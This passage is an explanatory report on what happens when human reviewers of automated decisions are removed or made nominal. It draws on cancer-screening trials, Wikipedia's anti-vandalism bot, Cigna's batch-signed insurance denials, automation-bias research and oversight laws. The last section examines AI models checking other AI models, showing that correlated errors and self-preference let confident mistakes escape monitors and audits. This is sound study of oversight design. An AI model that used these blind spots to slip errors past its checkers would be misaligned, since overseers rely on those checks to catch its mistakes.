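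The researchers who measured the result had little to gain from a favorable one. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the trial, and the software's maker provided only technical support. Lång had advised Siemens Healthineers, a different medical technology company. The radiologists knew which group's scans they were reading, which might have made them more careful, but they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

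The results may not carry over to every clinic, because all the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. The trial also counted just one screening per woman, so it can't show whether radiologists would rely too much on the software, or lose some of their skill, after years of using it.

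### Removing the last reader as well

A Spanish trial went further by testing a process in which software cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Cancer.fr, the mammograms of all 31,301 women in the trial went through both this AI process and standard double reading. The AI process cut the radiologists' work by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

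The two processes together found 252 cancers. Standard reading found 24 that the AI process missed, and the AI process found 54 that standard reading missed, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In total, standard reading found 198 and the AI process found 228. The software had scored 11 of the 24 missed cancers as low risk, so in ordinary use no radiologist would have looked at them. The trial harmed none of these women, because standard reading was still running and found their cancers.

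A clinic could reasonably prefer the process that finds 30 more cancers. But software alone would have given the 11 women an all-clear, which the totals don't show. Researchers could identify these women only because they ran both processes on the same mammograms. Unlike MASAI's design, this approach saves no work during the trial, but it shows exactly which errors the removed readers would have caught.

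Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. It found 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists and 2% fewer when AI worked alone, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field. Both results were within the limits the researchers had set, but the small difference between them favors keeping one radiologist.

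*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's breast screening program introduced AI, radiologists' workload fell by a third, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites will test whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

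### When Wikipedia lost its bot

The reverse has happened on Wikipedia, where the software stopped working and the people stayed. ClueBot NG is a program that quickly finds and undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, such as an insult inserted into a biography. In the first half of 2011 it broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments.

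Without the bot, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. Wikipedia's other defenses undid a smaller share of the edits made during the outages at first, but eventually caught up. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) credits the variety of these defenses, which include other bots, people with tools that speed up checking, and people who edit in a web browser. These defenses were also already handling much of the vandalism. At its strict setting, the bot catches only about 40% of it, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. If the bot had been left without the people, most of the vandalism would have stayed up.

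The outages did cause some harm. If 1,000 people an hour read an article, an insult that stays up for two hours instead of one reaches 1,000 more people. As reframetech points out, volunteers also had to spend considerable time cleaning up when they would rather have been writing. They managed for a few weeks, but might have given up if the bot had never returned.

The harm from removing a reviewer depends on the share of errors that nobody else would catch. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%, and removing one raises this to 20%. If they always catch the same errors, together they miss 20%, and removing one changes nothing. A reviewer's own catch rate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

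If *n* is the number of items, *e* the share with errors and *u* the share of those errors that only this reviewer would catch, removing the reviewer adds

*n* × *e* × *u*

escaped errors. MASAI kept this number low by taking the second reader away where *e* was tiny, and the software probably lowered *u* as well by pointing out spots that the first reader might have missed. On Wikipedia, *u* was close to zero for the bot if you count errors that nobody ever fixed, but much higher if you count those that nobody else would have fixed quickly. An organization has to decide how late a correction can come and still count. Carmelita Colvin's acquittal in Michigan, after nearly six years, came too late to save her a job.

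### Weaker evidence from moderation

Social media companies could run trials like these, but their published evidence is harder to interpret. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook in summer 2022. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement and immediately deleted those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what happened after them comes close to a randomized experiment.

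After a comment was deleted, the person who wrote it broke the rules less often. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other people also broke them less often. Hiding a comment had little effect. Software acting without a moderator can therefore do some good, at least against threats and incitement.

However, the study didn't compare the software with human moderators, and it measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. If the software wrongly deleted a harmless joke and the user stopped making such jokes, the study would have counted this as an improvement. One of its three authors, Cheng, worked at Meta.

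The companies' own success figures also leave out the genuine accounts and harmless videos that their software removed. This is true of both Meta's 80% fall in reports of fake celebrity accounts and YouTube's steady violative view rate in 2020. Meta's figure is at least based on reports from users rather than the model's own judgments, though Meta counted the reports. The MASAI trial, by contrast, published both its false alarms and its missed cases.

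### Five conditions for a safe removal

The screening trials and Wikipedia's outages have five things in common. First, people could measure the errors. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, and editors can usually agree on whether an edit is vandalism. MSN, by contrast, had no record of the dubious stories its editors had left out.

The outcomes also became known, even when nobody complained. A cancer that screening misses often grows until it causes symptoms, and Sweden's cancer registry then records it. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers could see how long each bad edit had lasted. By contrast, Australia canceled its Robodebt debts without establishing which people had been overpaid.

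The task was also stable, though less so than one might expect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammogram software at 12 British sites without letting it affect anyone's care, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to adjust the software's threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for an older version. Under MASAI's rule, that improvement would also change which women get a second reader, so a clinic should test each update before using it. News changes much faster, and MSN's software had to handle sites like BNN that could produce rewritten stories by the thousand.

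Removing a human reviewer has done no harm when another layer of review remained and could act before anyone complained. The MASAI trial kept a radiologist on every mammogram, and Wikipedia still had its volunteers. In contrast, nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times read the summer guide, which its writer had failed to check.

Finally, the change was easy to reverse. When the software in MASAI failed to process 342 mammograms, the hospital used standard double reading for them, because it still had the radiologists and the old procedure. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, had laid off hundreds of fraud investigators, so it couldn't simply send the cases back to them when the accusations multiplied.

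Meeting only some of these conditions is not enough to prevent harm. In 2020 YouTube kept people reviewing appeals and could bring its reviewers back, but it still took down many harmless videos in the meantime. Breast screening is an unusually favorable case because the second reader mainly performs one of the nine functions, detecting errors. The first reader can still ask for better images, call a consensus meeting and take responsibility for the decision. Removing a welfare caseworker can eliminate several of these functions at once.

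## Does putting a person back, or requiring one by law, catch the errors?

When an automated system fails in public, the usual remedy is to have a person check its work, and several laws now require this. People can do it well, as radiologists did in the MASAI trial, but those radiologists were specialists doing their normal work while researchers tracked the results. Moderators with quotas, and officials who must follow the same rules as the computer, work under much worse conditions.

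### The job that automation leaves to people

The problem is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over processes that operators used to control by hand. Engineers who considered operators unreliable automated everything they could and left them the remaining work, which was mostly watching the computer and taking over when it failed.

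People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but they can copy down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

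Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and handling a breakdown takes more skill than working an ordinary shift. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Judging the computer's decisions is harder still. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than an operator and takes more into account, then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". CNET's editors had a similar problem when they received a fluent draft with no notes to check it against.

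Bainbridge's argument fits some reviewers better than others. An operator watches a process that nearly always runs smoothly, while a moderator opens one doubtful post after another. A caseworker can also phone an employer and learn something that wasn't in the computer's data. Bainbridge's pessimism is most justified when reviewers have only the information the machine had.

### Experts who gave up the right answer

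Psychologists have studied automation bias more than any other weakness of reviewers. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias causes two kinds of error: people follow a wrong suggestion, or they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change theirs. They worked under time pressure for some assessments. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold.

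In 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, a net increase of nine wrong answers.

The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but that figure understates how often experts gave in to bad advice. The total includes assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so there was no bad advice to resist. If the AI wrongly contradicted a correct expert 100 times, for example, the experts gave in 38% of the time. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it seems to have made their errors larger.

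These experts also had the advantage of forming an opinion before they saw the machine's. Asking people to do this reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Most reviewers, such as an editor who opens a finished draft, see the machine's answer first.

Results vary a lot with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to people recruited from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers try to get through as many tasks as possible. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for hospitals, but outsourced moderators with strict targets are more like the online workers than like doctors.

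The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. In Michigan, the consultants' plan to make examiners get a manager's approval before disagreeing with the computer would have added this kind of effort.

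Most of these experiments measure whether people follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the general public with people at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, found rates of about 4% to 9%. But it couldn't measure how often people overlook a problem that no advice points to, because everyone received advice first. News editors may overlook errors more often than they follow bad advice, since nothing on the screen marks the false sentence.

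### Checking what a language model wrote

Reviewers catch more errors when they can check a draft against a reliable source. Most of the emergency doctors described earlier deleted the treatment the AI had invented, a concrete claim they could look for in the patient's record.

Having the AI explain itself doesn't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on the AI more. They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the table a figure came from makes checking easy, but a fluent paragraph about why a car loan costs a flat $1,000 a year doesn't.

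Even careful reviewers can make results worse if the machine is better at the task than they are. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Working together tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed them. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

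Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested narrower systems than today's language models. AI has improved so much since then that reviewers probably now change correct answers to wrong ones in more tasks. But an experiment that gives the person and the AI the same material can't measure what a reviewer could learn from a phone call, and missing facts were the main problem in Michigan.

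### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

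Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as their software gets better. If they miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers, they will miss 160 of the 1,000 errors from a system that errs on 10% of 10,000 items. With a better system that errs on 1%, they will miss 30 of 100. The share they miss nearly doubles, but 81% fewer errors go uncaught.

So the prevalence effect isn't a reason to reject better software, but an organization can't assume that the catch rate it measured for reviewers with the old system will hold with the new one. In this example, a manager who assumed so would expect only 16 errors to escape.

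Reviewers can encounter errors more often if they are sent the items most likely to contain them. In MASAI's early results, cancer was about 12 times as common among the women with the highest risk score as in the AI group as a whole. This may have helped the two radiologists who read those scans stay alert. But whoever read the low-risk scans had even less reason than usual to expect a cancer.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

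Some medical evidence supports Bainbridge's fear that skills would fade. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had started using AI to point out possible growths. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

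*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the study covered 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 patients where they would previously have found one. But the study wasn't randomized, and differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop.

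In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they were no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

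The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. AI had not helped Norway's experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. They also used it for only about 180 colonoscopies each. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, though the evidence is mixed. It would do the most harm in an organization that keeps a few reviewers for emergencies and gives them no regular practice.

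### 1.2 seconds per denial

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reviewers had too little time for their skill to matter much. Company records seen by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna had a list, called PxDx, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a doctor to sign. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

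Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but their review was almost entirely nominal because they had neither the time nor the information to find a mistake. Even at three minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full-time for two months. Muney said that reviewing every claim by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

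A later ProPublica story, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 Cigna doctors compare how many cases they had handled. Three former medical directors took the dashboard as a clear sign that Cigna valued speed. Cigna said it expects thorough and independent reviews and doesn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

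One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand.

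The records don't show how many denials were wrong, and some of the tests may have been unnecessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings and never prevents care, because the reviews happen after treatment. Patients sued, though Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in The Hospitalist, thought they would have a hard time winning.

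### What the rules demand of a reviewer

Cigna's doctors met the simplest requirement a rule can set, that a person take part. A law or contract can also require that person to be competent, to have the authority to change the result, and to have enough time to do the job.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Yes | Partly: the platform must reverse unjustified decisions | No | In force |
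| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In regulators' guidance | In regulators' guidance | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), exception from labeling | Partly | Yes | No | In force since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | No | In force since January 2025 |
| New York's FAIR News bill, first version | No | Yes | No | Legislators removed the duty |
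| Politico's union contract | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | No | Enforced by an arbitrator in 2025 |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per item. A fixed minimum would be crude, because reviewers could leave a file open without reading it. But without some limit on workload, an employer can hire competent people, give them full authority and still have them approve a case every second.

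Article 20 of the Digital Services Act covers appeals against a platform's decision to remove a post or to leave up one that a user has reported. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on these appeals, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. This goes further than Meta's promise about lost accounts, because it also protects users who lose a single post. But the rule only requires staff to supervise the decisions, so a platform could argue that a few qualified employees overseeing the software are enough, even if nobody reads most appeals.

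Requiring qualified staff is useful because ordinary reviewers often disagree. In 2023 Meta's software flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times for possible incitement. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules, according to the Oversight Board's later decision. Specialists then decided to leave it up, and the Board agreed.

GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Contracts, consent and specific laws can provide exceptions, but people can generally still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A token signature doesn't exempt an employer, because regulators' guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Cigna's batches would very probably fail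 that test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article to make it easier for companies to use fully automated decisions for contracts.

The AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must design the systems so that these people can stay aware of automation bias. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which include human oversight, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, the deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

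Even in full force, the Act might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

California's SB 1120 forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issue must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances, which a doctor can't do without opening the file. However, California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims before ProPublica reported on PxDx, and only a leak revealed how long Cigna's reviews lasted. The new law will do little unless regulators check insurers' records of how their doctors spend their time.

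### Labels for unreviewed news

The EU gives news publishers an incentive to have a person review AI-generated text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) set a fairly high standard for this exception. An editor must be able to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, which include checking facts and checking that sources are trustworthy. A spell-check, a written policy or a quick approval is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI followed by a human check of the grammar. This standard is much stricter than MSN's content policy, which allows articles that a person has merely "approved".

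If software makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. A poll like the one about Lilie James's death that MSN's software attached to a finished *Guardian* article would therefore probably need a label in the EU, though a label wouldn't have made that poll less cruel.

Publishers can comply with Article 50(4) without reviewing anything, as long as they label the text. Those that neither review nor label it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine is for the missing label, not for any errors. A careful editor who misses a mistake has still met the standard, and a regulator can find it hard to tell a careful editor from an inattentive one.

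The first version of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have required a human worker with the authority to "approve, deny, or modify" AI content to review it before publication. It also would have barred publishers from using generative AI in ways that eliminated workers' jobs or reduced their hours. The final version contains neither rule and only requires labels on content that AI has "substantially" created.

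The final bill also exempts anything eligible for copyright. Eligibility depends on how much a human author contributed, so the exemption rewards writing rather than checking. An editor who confirms every fact in an AI-written article but changes few words might still have to label it. Heavy rewriting might remove that requirement even if no one checked the facts.

New York legislators passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026. Journalists' unions support it, but press freedom groups object that the state would be telling newsrooms what to print and could ask a court to halt publication (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). As of October 1, Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on the bill (R Street Institute, *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, 2026), and her deadline is December 31. In November she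 vetoed a different bill requiring AI companies to warn users about inaccurate answers, partly because it might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). A law requiring newsrooms to employ reviewers would probably meet the same objection.

### A contract that a union could enforce

Journalists at Politico, an American political news site, ratified a union contract in 2024 that requires any AI used in newsgathering to have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards. The company must also give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would substantially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs.

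The union complained about two of Politico's AI tools. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers, citing the journalists' own work. According to the winning side's account, the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that text from both tools was published without human editing and contained errors, and that Politico had broken the contract.

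Politico later agreed to close the report tool and never revive the summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The contract stopped these errors by ending the products rather than by getting anyone to check them. It was also slow, as the ruling came 15 months after the union filed its first complaints in August 2024.

But the contract had an advantage over most laws because the people entitled to enforce it worked in the same newsroom and could see that nobody was editing the summaries. Cigna's patients, by contrast, received a letter signed by a doctor and could not tell how long the doctor had spent on their claims.

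### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the great majority of research shows people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Rules that rely on people to do this create a false sense of security, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. The rules also make officials and software companies less accountable, because there is always an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

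In several of the cases, the organization could point to a person, but that person had little chance of preventing the error or had failed to catch an obvious one. Microsoft blamed "human error" for its Ottawa travel guide, and Michigan counted some fraud findings as involving staff even though an employee had only clicked a box.

Defenders of human oversight can argue that the research is less bleak than Green suggests. The 2025 survey found much less automation bias when experts did their own jobs, and MASAI's radiologists overruled the software hundreds of times. These findings support oversight only where someone has shown that it works, which is close to Green's own position. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, present evidence that its form of human oversight is effective, and get public approval.

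Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors, as described earlier. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price add another function, treating people with dignity. A claimant in Michigan who reached a patient official by phone would have gained something even if the official could not change the result. Still, a government that wants these benefits should say so, because explaining decisions requires different training from correcting them.

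The most practical defense of requiring human review is that if a legislature drops the requirement, the agency may run the same system with nobody checking it. Even a weak rule gives the people affected something to enforce, as it did at Politico. But this defense works only when outsiders can find out whether the review is real. Many states had long required doctors to review medical denials, yet for more than a decade PxDx produced signed denials without patients knowing that the doctors hadn't opened their files.

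If Cigna had been required to produce the evidence Green demands, this problem would have come to light much sooner. The company would have had to give its doctors a set of claims that included some wrong denials and count how many they caught at 1.2 seconds per claim.

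## Can the lost checks be rebuilt by design?

Most organizations can't afford to have a skilled person read everything their software produces. They can instead have a second AI check the first, send people only the doubtful items, audit a sample, or limit how much harm the system can do before somebody stops it. No single design replaces all nine of the reviewers' functions, but they can combine several designs.

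### When two AIs make the same mistake

A second AI mainly replaces error detection. It can check every item, but it catches few errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first AI. Let *p* be the share of items the first AI gets wrong, *q* the share the second gets wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of items that both get wrong is then

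*p* × *q* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI judges, language models that decide which of two answers is better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

Suppose one such model does a job, a second repeats it as a check, and each gets 8% of items wrong. In 10,000 items, the first model makes 800 errors. The second would repeat only 64 of them if the two models' errors were unrelated, but at a correlation of 0.56 it repeats about 476. So although the second model is right 92% of the time, it catches only about 40% of the first model's errors. It also disputes about 324 of the first model's correct answers, and somebody has to settle all of the roughly 648 disagreements.

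Having the models vote helps less than one might expect. If three judges were each 92% accurate and their errors were unrelated, their majority verdict would be right 98% of the time. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the majority was right 93% of the time.

Weaker models shared fewer errors with the leading ones. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07. By the same formula, a small model that is right 66% of the time would flag about 440 of the 800 errors, more than the strong checker does, but it would also flag about 3,000 correct answers.

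Two 2025 studies had already suggested that better models might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

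*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

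Newer studies disagree about how bad the problem is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. However, the judges had to decide how two sentences relate, which people often disagree about, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge.

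The three leading models in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) were much less alike. They checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements, and their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A company therefore has to measure the overlap on its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often the checker accepts the first model's errors, because a checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of them.

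Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a small test of whether adding a second model as a reviewer catches more errors. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 items, which were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%, which still left 65 errors undetected. Two reviews by the other company's model found almost as many, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models.

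AI checkers do better when they can test a claim as well as read it. At OpenAI, an AI reviews every proposed change to the company's code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search all the code and run it than when it saw only the change. This access also restores some of a human reviewer's ability to get missing information. OpenAI deliberately lets the AI miss some real problems to keep false alarms low, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

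Anthropic uses and sells a similar tool. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. These figures count comments, so they don't show what share of errors the tool catches. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they would have missed it. Anthropic still has a person approve every change.

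### Sending people only the doubtful items

In the simplest form of selective routing, the system gives each item a confidence score and sends items that score below a threshold to a person. Disagreement between two AIs can also trigger human review.

A more complex method, called *learning to defer*, also estimates whether a person would do better. Suppose software is right about 60% of blurred photos and reviewers are right about 55%. Sending the photos to reviewers would make the results worse, even though the software's confidence is low. Jokes in a local dialect should go to reviewers if they are right about 99% of them and the software is right about 90%, even if its confidence is fairly high. Training the system to make these estimates requires past cases that record the software's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. A company that has dismissed its reviewers may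 have no recent records of this kind.

Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 items, and the 1,000 least certain items contain 350 of them. If reviewers see only those 1,000 items and catch 80% of the errors in them, they stop 280 errors and the other 220 get through.

Reading all 10,000 items would have stopped 400 errors, so routing achieves 70% of the benefit with 10% of the work. Reviewers may also stay more alert, because more than a third of the items they see are wrong. But 220 errors escape, more than twice as many as under full review. Reviewers saw and missed 70 of them. Better reviewers couldn't catch the other 150, because the software had assigned them high confidence scores and nobody looked at them.

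Sending the confident items to another AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper grading model, even when the researchers let them reason at length. A fixed rule, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, gives no confidence score to compare with a threshold.

An agency can protect people from high-confidence errors by routing cases according to the stakes as well as the software's confidence score. For example, it can send every fraud accusation to a caseworker, whatever its score. This gives caseworkers more work, which may tempt them to rush.

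Meta routes changes to its own software in this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can go live without human review. One model ranks each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%, while changes from AI tools with good records can qualify if they are among the safest 50%. A language model then reads the change and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it is safe. RADAR excludes some sensitive code altogether, and changes that fail a check go to a person.

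By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers later undid them a third as often. But RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Meta could find out what human reviewers would have added by also sending them a random share of the qualifying changes.

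Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand. The paper says none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means a reviewer would have missed them too. This is useful evidence, but it's hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed. If the one-fiftieth figure is right, RADAR probably explains little of the 40% rise in incidents that Reuters reported at Meta in August. Even if RADAR had handled half of all changes, it would have caused only about 2% of the incidents.

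Like any confidence score, the risk ranking can miss harmful changes that look safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, leaving the other 40% among the changes it didn't flag.

### What a clean sample can prove

A company can look for confident errors with a sample audit, which takes little staff time. In the example above, checking 300 random items from the 9,000 that nobody reviewed would turn up about five errors. The company would learn of a problem that its confidence scores had not revealed, and it could use the corrected items to help retrain the software.

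An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If a share *p* of items contains errors, the probability that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. So if 300 random items contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

One percent may be fine for photo captions. In Robodebt's 1.15 million reviews, it would have meant about 11,500 wrong decisions.

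The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who catches 80% of errors can rule out only error rates above 1.25%, and one who catches 29%, like the peer reviewers of medical trials, can rule out only rates above about 3.4%. If the auditor is an AI that shares the system's blind spots, finding no errors is even weaker evidence that the error rate is low.

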